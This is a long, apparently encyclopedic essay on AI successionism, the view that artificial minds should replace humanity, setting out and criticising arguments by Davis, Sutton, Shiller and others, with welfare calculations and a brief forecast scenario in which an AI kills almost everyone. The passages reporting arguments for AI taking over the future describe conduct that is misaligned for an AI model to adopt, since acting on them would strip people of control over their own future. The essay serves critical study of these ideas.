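# AI successionism as a political and social movement

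## What AI successionism claims

AI successionism is the view that artificial minds should take humanity's place in the world. The journalist Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), defined successionists as people "who think that artificial intelligence is our rightful heir", the next step in the evolution of the cosmos. Samuel writes that they believe AIs could become morally better than humans, and so think it wrong to hold the machines back or even to give them human values. They think humans should instead build a successor and hand the world over to it, even if humans go extinct as a result.

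*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. *Alignment* is the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. A *moral patient* is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A dog is one, unlike a car, because cruelty wrongs the dog as well as upsetting its owner. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI could be a moral patient, and much successionist argument depends on the claim that it could. A *successor AI* is an artificial mind, or a population of them, that would inherit control of the future from humans.

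Samuel's definition combines several beliefs, and not every successionist holds them all. Hostility to alignment is the clearest example. Nina Panickssery writes in *Why I am not a successionist* that a large part of the AI safety community would endorse a sufficiently advanced and well-aligned AI replacing humanity. That is one critic's impression rather than a count, but people could clearly hold this view, and they would want AI to be aligned before it replaced us. A slightly wider definition includes them: AI successionism is the view that it would be good, or is our duty or purpose, for artificial minds to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, even if humans die out.

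### Five claims that people run together

Someone who talks about AI succeeding humanity may be making any of these claims:

1. Succession will happen.
2. Succession would be acceptable.
3. Succession would be good.
4. Humans have a duty to bring it about.
5. Bringing it about is what humanity is for.

A successionist thinks succession is good, a duty, or humanity's purpose. Someone who only expects or tolerates it is not a successionist. These views range from the weakest commitment to the strongest, but a person can hold any of them without the next stronger one, and sometimes without the next weaker one. For example, someone can think succession would be wonderful but expect that nobody will ever achieve it.

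Elon Musk gave a well-known example of expecting succession without approving of it. "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," he wrote on Twitter in August 2014, adding that this was unfortunately more and more probable. A bootloader, as Arena's *The Silicon Man* explains, is the small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the main system and then has no more work to do. Musk thought humans might similarly bring about digital superintelligence and then have no further role.

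People who build AI can be in the same position. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo reports a conversation with a man who works at one of the big AI labs. He expects a superintelligence to rule over humanity permanently and believes nobody can now stop it, but he told Teslo, "It's not my preferred outcome."

The prediction has two parts, which David Shapiro separates in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026): machines will surpass humans, and they will then replace us. Shapiro, who says he used to hold the successionist view, thinks machines will certainly surpass humans at practically everything that matters, because people never stop wanting better machines. He doubts that the machines will then replace us, arguing that people want to go on existing and that investors will not pay for their own replacement. He writes that "Just because machines COULD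 replace us does not mean they SHOULD or WILL," but says people tend to see that machines could replace us and conclude that they will, and some then begin to wonder whether they should.

He is right that something can be inevitable without being good. Everyone alive will die, but few people conclude from this that dying is good. Nor can anyone have a duty to bring about something that will happen whatever they do. A successionist who believes both that succession is certain and that we have a duty to work for it must mean a narrower duty, such as influencing which successor arrives, or how soon.

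The gap between acceptable and good is smaller and easier to miss. At a gathering in New York in September 2025, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if humans did not survive. AI systems learn from human writing, he reasoned, so in some sense the human spirit would live on, and "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with it". A man can be okay with his children selling the family house after his death without hoping that they will. Press coverage does not always keep the two apart. Frank Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, opens by describing people who are "pretty okay with" the subjugation, replacement or destruction of humanity. The headline attributes a hope to them and the opening only a tolerance. (Landymore is reporting an essay in the Wall Street Journal by David A. Price, who calls these people "cheerful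 apocalyptics".)

Panickssery distinguishes another position that looks like approval. She thinks that if human extinction were close to inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a *worthy successor*, which is AI market researcher and podcast host Dan Faggella's term for an AI so capable and morally valuable that humans should be glad to give way to it. But she rejects the idea that such an AI could be better than our own descendants and that we should therefore choose it over them. Her distinction shows that "good" in the definition has to mean more than preferring a universe with thoughtful machines to an empty one, which nearly anyone might. A successionist prefers, or would at least be glad to see, a future led by machines even when a future led by humans is possible.

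Someone can think an outcome is good without thinking that anyone must work for it. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on a forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good), describes both attitudes within that movement. Some members regard a future dominated by beings beyond humanity, whether biological or computational, as highly positive. Others also say that the movement should make such a future one of its goals. Ordinary morality allows the first attitude without the second. For example, it is good if a stranger donates a kidney, but most people would not say the stranger had to. But anyone who believes that we must always bring about the best result available to us, and that succession is that result, must also believe that we have to work for it.

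The idea of duty also covers two separate claims, that humans should create conscious AIs and that they should give way to any that exist. The title of Faggella's interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes only the second claim. Similarly, nobody has to have children, but parents must look after the children they have. According to Shapiro, Faggella himself accepts both duties and thinks humans should "give rise to a superior species and then step aside."

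*The Silicon Man* goes further and claims that humans have a purpose, concluding that "Man evolved to mine the silicon." The essay means purpose in the sense that a finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts, which requires no designer. A duty need not be a purpose of this kind. For example, anyone walking past a pond has a duty to pull out a drowning child, but nobody thinks that passers-by exist in order to do it.

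Having a purpose is not always a reason to be pleased. The essay cites a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick in which humans learn that aliens bred them for food. They would then have a purpose but no reason to embrace it. Musk's 2014 bootloader remark also described a purpose without endorsing it, and he hoped it was false. So someone who accepts the claim about purpose is a successionist only if they also endorse that purpose. *The Silicon Man* endorses it on the condition that the superintelligence is good, and calls this condition the shakiest part of the case.

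### Two questions that divide successionists

People who agree that succession would be good can still disagree about whether humans must die out or need only lose their dominant position. Under Samuel's definition, successionists would accept human extinction for the sake of succession but need not want it. Humans might survive as a small and unimportant part of a world run by machines. According to *The Silicon Man*, Musk has estimated that at least 99 percent of all intelligence in the future will be digital.

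For most people there is an enormous difference between those outcomes. The lab employee who spoke to Teslo dislikes the thought of permanent rule by AI, but he finds it "much better" than his worst fear, which is that everyone dies. The definition covers both because in both cases the leading place passes to machines and the successionist is glad of it. (A handover of decisions to AI for the benefit of humans is a different proposal, since human interests remain the point of it.)

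Émile Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, objects to the term "AI successionism" in the essay *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026). The essay distinguishes a "coexistence view", in which humans keep living beside the superior beings they have created, from a "replacement view", in which those beings take over and our species ends. Torres considers lasting coexistence wholly implausible, arguing that humans would be of no use to their new rulers and would consume resources the rulers could use for something else.

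One reply could draw on Shapiro, who says that humans, though no saints, try to preserve many other forms of life. But he also thinks machines might not care about life at all, and humans have driven many species to extinction while protecting others. No one has observed a superintelligence, so both arguments are largely guesses about how one would behave. If Torres is right, though, the human survival that some successionists hope for cannot last.

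Public statements often leave unclear what would happen to humans. Torres, in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), discusses a post from 5 October 2026 in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The post lacks the regret he expressed in 2014 and reads most naturally as a claim that succession would be good. Many readers took it to mean that AI should replace our species, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying. But the metaphor does not necessarily imply that humans would disappear, since a computer may keep its bootloader, inactive, after starting up.

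Successionists also disagree about whether any sufficiently powerful AI would be a fit heir, or only one that is conscious and good. Faggella sets a high standard. In *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, he describes his interview series as a search for the kinds of intelligence that "deserve to steer the future". In his New York talk, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry the flame further. If consciousness is what matters, an unconscious AI that wiped out humanity would be a disaster by Faggella's own standard, because consciousness would be lost.

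Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, has faith, as Samuel describes it, in the universe's drive toward ever more intelligent systems. He wants people to help it along by developing advanced AI as fast as they can. The researcher in New York was reconciled to extinction because AIs descend from human writing, a standard an AI could meet without being conscious or kind.

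Anyone who would welcome only a conscious and benevolent successor has strong reasons to fear the wrong one, and may want the same research and delays as people who reject succession altogether. Someone who would welcome any successor more intelligent than humans has much less reason to wait.

### Testing the definition

Someone who expects AI to replace humanity within ten years but dreads it is not a successionist, however certain they are. The closest real example is the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the group expects AI to match the abilities of an AI lab's employees some time in 2027, and thinks such AI could then improve itself beyond anyone's control. In one of the group's scenarios, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and has robots scan the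 victims' brains for storage. This would be succession, but the group says of the path that leads there that "we're in a very bad position." Someone who dreads succession would still not be a successionist if they worked at an AI lab. Many people would find it worse to build what one dreads than to build what one believes in, but that is an objection to conduct, and the definition covers only beliefs.

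Advocates of AI rights believe that some AIs are, or will become, moral patients, and want laws to protect them. They hope that humans and AIs will live side by side with neither in charge of the other. They are not successionists, just as animal rights campaigners can give weight to animals' interests without wanting animals to take control. But equal voting rights could put AIs in charge. According to *The Silicon Man*, a digital mind could copy itself for little more than the cost of the energy. If every copy had a vote, AIs would soon outvote humans. An advocate who foresaw and welcomed this outcome would be a successionist, but one who wanted to limit copying would not.

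The hardest case to classify is a researcher who says she would accept human extinction, but only if a conscious AI took our place. If "accept" means only that she would not object, she has gone no further than the researcher in New York. But her condition suggests she thinks a conscious successor would be good enough to justify the loss of humanity. On that reading she is a successionist, but only about conscious AI. She might still oppose every current AI project, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious. A campaign to slow AI down could therefore include successionists.

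Finally, the definition excludes anyone who wants all humans gone and nothing to follow them. Les U. Knight's Voluntary Human Extinction Movement comes close to this view. Eulogies for Everyone's *The World* (2026) describes the movement's reasons as ecological and notes that it denies being misanthropic. Its supporters would be happy with a planet of forests and whales with no one in charge, but a successionist would consider that a waste, because the most intelligent thing on Earth would have disappeared without a successor.

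### A private opinion or a public force

These distinctions concern what people believe about the distant future, which most free societies treat as a private matter. Shapiro describes the number of people calling for succession as "growing, but still small", and does not expect even a sizeable minority of the public to follow Faggella. If that is right, successionism may be one of the many strange positions that philosophers debate and everyone else can safely ignore.

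The number of people who hold the view may be a poor guide to its influence, though. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview about Silicon Valley culture, reports the guest's argument that very few people have the skill to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs become "load-bearing" for decisions that could affect all of civilisation. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit treats the view as a social phenomenon and predicts that ideologies of this kind will spread because people find the risks of AI painful to think about and are comforted to hear that their replacement would be no catastrophe. Whether either of them is right depends on who holds the view, how many they are and what they do about it. The same facts bear on whether AI successionism is a private philosophical opinion or a social and political force that the public needs to study and answer.

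## The arguments for wanting AI to succeed humanity

Successionists make three main arguments for their view, and need only one of them to work. The writer Ginevra Davis argues that humans exist to build greater minds. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that AI is bound to succeed us and that we should welcome this. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that artificial beings could live better lives than ours.

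### The argument from purpose

Davis makes her case in *The Silicon Man*, the Arena essay that takes up Musk's remark about bootloaders. It has five steps:

1. A thing can have a purpose that nobody gave it. Its purpose is the job that explains why it exists and that it in fact does.
2. Humans exist because evolution needed someone to build superintelligence, and building it will be the most important thing they ever do.
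3. A purpose counts as a meaning of life only if it is cosmic in scale, touches ordinary people's lives and is good.
4. Building superintelligence passes all three tests.
5. So building superintelligence is the meaning of human life.

Davis thinks evolution gave humanity the purpose of building silicon-based minds, much as it gave the finch's beak the job of cracking nuts. Her evidence is that carbon forms molecules that hold together at room temperature but that lightning or sunlight can still break apart, so carbon-based life could start by itself. Silicon makes excellent computer chips, but no natural process could line up atoms precisely enough to produce one. She concludes that carbon-based minds had to come first and build the silicon ones.

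Superintelligence would matter on a cosmic scale. Davis thinks it would also be connected to ordinary lives, because companies train AI models on vast amounts of human writing. A mind developed from those models would contain small traces of nearly everyone who has posted online.

The comparison with the beak is weak. Finches whose beaks cracked nuts ate better and left more young, which helps to explain why later finches have such beaks. Building a superintelligence cannot explain human intelligence in the same way, because no early human left more children by doing it. We have intelligence because it helped our ancestors to find food, make tools and get along with one another. Evolution cannot favour a trait because of something it will make possible a hundred thousand years later. Davis puts the evolutionary "need" in quotation marks and asks readers to imagine an "evolution fairy" who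 plans the sequence, but the explanation depends on that planning, which evolution does not do.

Davis also points out that the sequence runs only one way, since superintelligence could not exist without us and we would not exist if it had come first. The same is true of cart horses and cars, yet cart horses did not exist in order to bring about cars. People bred strong horses to pull carts long before anyone built a car, and would hardly have bothered if cars had come first.

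She could still appeal to the other half of her definition and say that our purpose is whatever we contribute most. But a thing's largest effect need not be its purpose. Cyanobacteria began filling the air with oxygen more than two billion years ago, which made animal life possible. That is their largest effect, but the oxygen is a waste product.

Even if humans do have this function, it does not follow that anyone has a reason to carry it out. Evolution has given us a much clearer function, reproduction, but a couple who decide not to have children have not failed in any duty. Similarly, in Nozick's thought experiment, the humans whom aliens breed for food would have no reason to let themselves be eaten.

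Davis agrees, so she requires a meaning of life to be good as well. But then its goodness is the whole reason to pursue it. People would have a reason to build a good superintelligence even if they didn't exist for that purpose, and no purpose could make it right to build a terrible one. The argument from purpose therefore depends on a separate argument that succession is good, which would be enough on its own.

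A purpose might still be a comfort, and Davis wants one that could help an ordinary person through bad times. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* offers a less demanding way to find one. It argues that making such beings could give our lives more meaning, partly because lives like ours would then continue after we die. This argument requires no claim about what evolution needed. It also doesn't require humans to disappear, since parents normally hope to spend some years alongside their children.

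Davis does not claim to know what ultimately matters, or even that anything does, but she thinks humans are unlikely to be the best judges. She therefore thinks we cannot lose by building superintelligence. If something really matters, it should be visible from many angles, and far greater minds should be able to find it. If nothing does, then "we did no harm by trying".

Something of value can be lost whether or not the universe has an ultimate point. Davis suggests that without such a point, our sense that things matter would be an illusion. But people would still feel pain and care about things, and a parent whose child died would not be consoled to hear that value was never part of the universe.

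If there is a moral truth, a superintelligence might discover it and not care. Davis quotes a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then 17 and is now one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence would kill everyone. He thought a superintelligence had a better chance than any human of finding out what is right, "having the power to implement it, and wanting to implement it". Davis argues mainly for the first of these three claims, but knowing what is right doesn't guarantee wanting to do it, just as a swindler can know that fraud is wrong. She attributes Yudkowsky's later change of mind to his losing faith that life has a meaning, but someone could keep that faith and still doubt that an AI would act on what it found.

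Near the end of the essay, Davis compares humans to the ants that died when New York City was built and could never have understood the project. This is an odd comparison for her to make, because the ants had no reason to help.

### The argument from inevitability

Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "succession to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is certain. He reasoned that no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

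Even if every step is right, the argument does not show that AI succession is inevitable. Its conclusion also allows for people with enhanced brains to take charge of the future, and in that case artificial minds would not have replaced humanity.

Countries can sometimes hold back even though there is no world government. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Sutton could reply that those chemicals had affordable substitutes, whereas a country that gave up superintelligence might fear domination by one that did not. That difference makes restraint harder, but not impossible.

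Sutton's claims that researchers will understand intelligence and then surpass the human level are the hardest to dispute, because he sets no date. But without a date, they give nobody a reason to hurry, even if succession is certain to come at some point in the next thousand years.

The survival of chimpanzees depends on what humans decide, which supports the claim that power goes to the most intelligent. Many people would dispute that claim because physics professors do not run the world, but the difference in intelligence between a professor and a president is tiny compared with that between a human and a chimpanzee. When Sutton discussed the subject in 2023 with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, Agüera y Arcas said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is hard to reconcile with the many species humans have wiped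 out, even if they did so mostly unintentionally, through hunting and farming. Sutton's argument, however, depends only on a shift of power, which those who lose it might survive.

Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* lists the points the speakers at that event agreed on. One was that technological progress often looks inevitable, but history is full of unforeseen downturns, and culture and individual decisions can make a difference. If Sutton accepts this, he should be less certain than he sounded two years later.

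He also goes beyond prediction. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he told a conference in the city that AI is the next step in the evolution of the universe and that "We should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure." The abstract of Sutton's talk *The future of AI*, from February 2026, makes the connection explicit. AI can be viewed as inevitable, it reads, "in which case it should be embraced". (Effective accelerationists reach a similar conclusion from thermodynamics.)

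Succession, like death, could be inevitable without being good. Courage is a good response to anything inescapable, but pride makes sense only if the outcome is good. If some kind of succession is certain, it is more useful to compare possible successors than to compare succession with a future without it. Sutton accepts that some outcomes would be good and others bad, so his argument, if sound, is a reason to work on what kind of AI takes over.

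Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps but still made this point in several ways. Sutton had suggested that we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and be proud of them. Patel answered that Nazis were human too, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis however closely related they were. Sutton said he was open to change because he thought the present state of the world was "pretty bad". Patel replied that Russians under the tsar could have said the same, but would have been wise to ask what kind of change they were getting before supporting it.

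Patel proposed treating AI as sensible parents treat their children. They try to raise a daughter to be honest and to refuse to do harm, without planning her career for her. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said that this does not stop parents from giving their children a good education. Patel's argument is stronger. Disagreement about morality makes it harder to choose an AI's values, but an AI that nobody tried to influence would still have values of some kind.

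An engineer who believes that superintelligence is inevitable, because someone else will build it anyway, may feel that their own contribution makes no difference. That is true only if their contribution affects neither when superintelligence arrives nor what it is like. The belief can also be partly self-fulfilling, because Sutton's argument starts from humanity's failure to act together, and people who think that acting together is hopeless are unlikely to try.

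Some of Sutton's reasons for optimism do not depend on inevitability. He told Patel that humans have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so success would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He also divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life produces beings it has designed. But a later stage is not always better. For example, astronomers expect the stars to burn out eventually. Sutton adds that any change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it will happen whatever people choose.

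### The argument from better lives

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), offers the most careful of the three arguments. It has five steps:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds with every morally important feature of natural ones, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to leave out much of what makes human lives go badly, such as ageing, cruelty and prejudice.
3. If we can make future generations much better off at a fairly low cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
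4. Resources are limited, and they would support better lives if they went to artificial beings instead of humans.
5. So, once all this is possible, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

He concludes that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he rules out force and suicide. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He does not want to stop anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether it would be wrong for humanity to continue.

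The third step is the argument's main moral claim. Shiller defends it by starting from the common belief that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves a little by ruining the climate for our descendants. A different climate policy would lead different people to meet and have children, so the people who suffer in the ruined world would never have existed otherwise. Most of us still think ruining the climate would be wrong. If so, Shiller argues, we must care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. And if it is wrong to choose a worse-off population over a better-off one for a small gain, then presumably we also have some reason to choose a better-off one when it requires a small sacrifice.

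This is a strong argument, but in the climate example there will be people either way. The example shows that we should care about the welfare of whoever comes after us. Someone could accept this and still hold that a good human future is enough, just as parents who would never harm their child need not select the embryo with the best prospects. Shiller disagrees, including about embryos, and compares his view to the ethicist Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child they expect to have the best life.

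One of the three objections Shiller answers is that imperfection gives human lives their depth. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections turned out to be good for them. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery, and he adds that nobody teaches their children to handle money badly so that they will appreciate solvency later.

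Some people would rather improve humans than replace them. He replies that building a good design from scratch is probably easier than repairing one that evolution did not make easy to repair, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. His argument depends on how human enhancement and AI develop, and he could turn out to be wrong.

The remaining objection is that humans add to the world's variety, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial beings could be far more varied than we are. He adds that keeping a small number of humans for the sake of diversity would be in the spirit of his proposal. This is a significant concession, because the proposal would then no longer require human extinction.

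Shiller invites sceptics to say what is valuable about humans that an artificial being could not also have. But people do not always value things for qualities that something else could have in greater amounts. Parents would not exchange their daughter for a happier and cleverer girl, and they would be baffled if asked which of her features justified the refusal. Shiller could answer that his proposal takes no one's daughter away, because the humans it would prevent from being born do not exist yet. That is a fair reply about individuals, but people can also be attached to things that outlast individuals, such as a language or a family line, and may want them to continue without believing they are the best of their kind.

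Faggella's ethical argument resembles Shiller's but starts from consciousness instead of welfare. He suggests that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He argues that if AI could carry it further than we can and have experiences far beyond ours, it would be parochial to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". According to the page for Faggella's podcast, Martin Rees similarly regards humanity as a stepping stone beyond Darwinian life.

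Faggella's torch metaphor doesn't show that AI should replace humanity, because a torch can light another without going out. If consciousness is precious, that is a reason both to spread it and to protect the conscious beings who already exist. Humans would have to give way to AI only if there were not enough resources for both, so Faggella's argument depends on Shiller's claim about limited resources.

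### The charge of speciesism

*Speciesism* is giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Successionists often make this accusation against people who want humans to stay in control, as Larry Page reportedly did against Musk. Shiller sees something selfish in the fear of replacement and compares attachment to our species with bias towards one's own race or sex.

The charge draws on a principle that is hard to reject. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) states that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. Anyone who thinks that cruelty to a conscious robot would be fine because it is made of silicon would need to explain why silicon matters.

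But the principle applies to how we treat beings who exist, and does not require us to create them. A couple who decide not to have a child have not discriminated against anyone, because there is no child to wrong. And if humans and conscious AIs have equal status, replacing the humans would be as wrong as replacing the AIs.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. Almost everyone would want humanity to fight back, and Alexander suspects even Page would. He asks whether a Native American who did not want English colonists to wipe out Native Americans would have been racist, which would be a strange use of the word. He argues that the aliens would be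 violating basic rights to life, liberty and property, which do not depend on who is superior.

This reply works well against violent takeover, but it does not apply to Shiller's proposal, in which nobody attacks anyone. To reject that proposal, a defender of humanity has to argue that it is acceptable for people to favour their own kind when they decide how the future should go.

Shulman and Bostrom are suspicious of versions of this idea, because people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing many human groups. In a more respectable version, we owe more to members of our own communities than to distant strangers. States already act on this principle when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. But it would not reliably favour humans, because an AI that had worked for years as someone's assistant might belong to their community more than a person on the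 other side of the world does.

The charge of speciesism is therefore justified against people who would ignore the interests of conscious machines. But it does not show that anyone has to create those machines, or that humans should let the machines replace them.

### Ten humans or a hundred digital minds

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the way one counts. Suppose the same resources can support either 10 humans or 100 digital minds. Each human has a welfare of 5. Each digital mind also has a welfare of 5 if it is conscious, and 0 if it is not. All the digital minds have the same design, so either all are conscious or none are.

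On the *total view*, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. The humans' total is 10 × 5 = 50. The digital minds' total is 100 × 5 = 500 if they are conscious and 0 if they are not. If the chance that they are conscious is *p*, their expected total, which weights each possibility by its probability, is 500*p*. This exceeds 50 whenever *p* exceeds 10 percent.

Judged by expected value, someone who thought there was only a one in five chance that the minds were conscious would still have to favour replacement, by 100 to 50. But there would be a four in five chance of a world with no one in it. Many people would refuse that gamble, and they could do so while holding the total view, because judging gambles by their expected value is a separate assumption.

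Real digital minds might need much less energy than the ones in the example. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That would be 120 times as much life from the same energy, and the threshold would fall below 1 percent. They list several other ways digital minds could get more welfare from the same resources, such as thinking thousands of times faster than humans, which would fit thousands of years of experience into one, or feeling pleasure as intense as the pain of the worst torture. With advantages like these, even a tiny chance of consciousness would be enough to favour replacement. To a successionist, this shows how much is at stake, while others will take it as evidence that adding up welfare in this way is a mistake.

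*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the idea that one digital mind might have a stronger claim than one human with the idea that many digital minds might outweigh humans collectively. In the example, no digital mind has a stronger claim than any human, and the digital minds outweigh humans only because there are more of them. Someone could believe that a being capable of greater joy has a stronger claim to resources and still deny that many ordinary claims add up to a reason for ending humanity.

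The calculation also depends on conscious AIs being happy. If there is a 20 percent chance that the AIs are conscious, and conscious ones are equally likely to have a welfare of 5 or −5, their expected total welfare is zero, far below the total for humans. Shiller avoids this problem by assuming that we will know how to design minds that flourish.

Other ways of counting give different thresholds. Suppose that replacement would cost the ten living humans all of their welfare:

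| What counts | Replacement wins if | Chance of consciousness needed |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 500*p* > 50 | More than 10% |
| Total welfare, with losses to living people counting three times | 500*p* > 150 | More than 30% |
| Total welfare, with losses to living people counting ten times | 500*p* > 500 | No chance is high enough |
| Average welfare, with an empty world counting as zero | 5*p* > 5 | No chance is high enough |
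| Only the welfare of people who already exist | 0 > 50 | No chance is high enough |

The last row represents what philosophers call a strict person-affecting view. Shulman and Bostrom quote its slogan from the philosopher Jan Narveson, "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". The view protects living humans completely, but it also implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject it for that reason, and suggest that a weaker version, which gives living people extra weight, may appeal to more of them. The second and third rows are examples of that version, and the table shows how much the answer depends on the weight chosen.

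If killing people is always wrong, rather than a large harm to be weighed against benefits, no number of happy machines can justify it. But neither a ban on killing nor extra weight on harm is a strong objection to gradual replacement. If the ten humans live out their lives in comfort and have no children, they lose little, and the threshold moves back towards 10 percent. They would still lose grandchildren and the knowledge that people will carry on what they cared about. Shiller thinks they need not despair, and if Danaher is right, artificial offspring might supply some of what they had lost. The last generation's distress may be the main harm of peaceful replacement, and how much they would mind is a question about human psychology.

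### Why not both?

Shulman and Bostrom argue that we may not have to choose between humans and machines, because advanced AI could create enormous wealth. They compare three policies: give all resources to humans, give all of them to digital minds, or give digital minds 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. On the total view, the third policy is about 99.99 percent as good as giving digital minds everything. They estimate that, from an ordinary human point of view, it may be at least 90 percent as good as giving humans everything, because 0.01 percent of that wealth would still be far more than we have now.

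To check the first part with the invented numbers, suppose that resources grow 10,000 times, enough to support 100,000 humans or a million digital minds. Setting aside 0.01 percent for humans keeps the ten original humans alive and leaves room for 999,900 digital minds. If the digital minds are conscious, the total is 4,999,550, compared with 5,000,000 under full replacement, so keeping the humans lowers the total by less than one part in ten thousand. If the digital minds are not conscious, full replacement leaves a universe with no value, while the compromise still has ten people in it.

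Someone who cared only about expected total welfare would still choose full replacement over the compromise, because it would produce a hundredth of a percent more welfare. But ending humanity for so small a gain would take extraordinary confidence in one moral theory. Anyone with doubts about the total view, or about machine consciousness, has a good reason to take the compromise.

This is the best reply to the argument from better lives because it accepts nearly all of that argument. Even if artificial minds are conscious, happier than us and far more numerous, humans can still have a future. Shiller's claim about scarce resources is plausible if we are dividing up one crowded planet, but much less plausible if the successors can use the resources of other planets and stars.

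Such an arrangement would be hard to sustain, as Shulman and Bostrom recognize, and Torres thinks that humans would not survive for long beside their superiors. A universal basic income, for instance, could run out quickly if digital minds had an equal right to it and could copy themselves at will. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying, arguing that we would surely limit human births too if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. They also suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold the arrangement, but worry about whether it is right to design a mind to agree. If these safeguards would fail, coexistence might be only a slower kind of replacement, which would be a reason not to create the successors until someone had found better safeguards.

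### The successor we are likely to get

All three arguments depend on what the successor is like. Alexander describes two extremes in Astral Codex Ten. In one, AIs like the robots of science fiction live peacefully with humans for a while and then settle the galaxy, where they make art, argue about philosophy and remember us fondly. In the other, an AI with no consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something between the two, which he could regard as a catastrophe or as basically fine, depending on the details.

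Alexander would be more willing to accept a successor that was conscious, because if consciousness disappeared forever, everything of value might be lost. He would also prefer distinct individuals to a single hive mind, and a successor that did not want to replace humanity by force. Finally, it should care about things such as art, science and philosophy. Any AI would study physics if it helped with its goals, but music may be an accident of the human brain that a ruthlessly efficient machine would lack. He does not think that people can guarantee a good outcome by merging with AI, since a human partner would soon only slow the machine down. In chess, teams of grandmasters and programs beat programs alone for about ten years, but the grandmasters no longer add anything.

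He doubts that an AI that met these conditions would appear by default. If each of the four conditions had a 70 percent chance of being met (another invented number) and they were independent, the chance of meeting all four would be about 24 percent. They are probably not independent, so the real figure could be higher. But people who think each condition is likely can still be wrong to expect all four.

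It is therefore a mistake to defend the succession we are likely to get by arguing that some succession could be good. Similarly, a parent shouldn't hand a baby to a random stranger just because some strangers would make excellent guardians. Shiller avoids this mistake because his conclusion applies only once we can design beings with much better lives than ours. Sutton comes close to making it. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, but he tells audiences to embrace succession without saying which kind. Davis ends her essay by announcing that "The die has been cast," even though she calls the goodness of superintelligence the most tenuous part of her case.

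A successionist could reply that a human future is not guaranteed to be good either. Humans have fought terrible wars and treated animals horribly, and they may keep doing so as long as they are in charge. That is a fair point, but humans who stay in charge can still create a successor later, and they could not count on a successor to bring them back once it had replaced them.

Waiting would also sacrifice very little by the successionists' own standards. If a good successor would flourish for a billion years, a century's delay would lose one ten-millionth of that future. On the total view, the delay would be worth it if it improved the odds of a good successor by more than one part in ten million. The main exception is if waiting would let someone more careless build a successor first.

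## How the view relates to transhumanism and posthumanism

*Transhumanism* is the view that people should use technology to enhance themselves beyond present human limits. A transhumanist might want to live for five hundred years, remember every book they read, or run their mind on a computer. Transhumanists and successionists both look forward to a world led by beings far more capable than we are, and they often describe it in the same words, but transhumanists hope to become those beings themselves.

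*Posthumanism* is the wider view that beings who are no longer human should or will follow us. (Literary scholars also use the word for a critique of humanism.) Successionists are posthumanists in the first sense. So are transhumanists who want people to change until they are no longer human, but not those who would be content with better eyesight and fifty more years of life.

### From Huxley to the mind children

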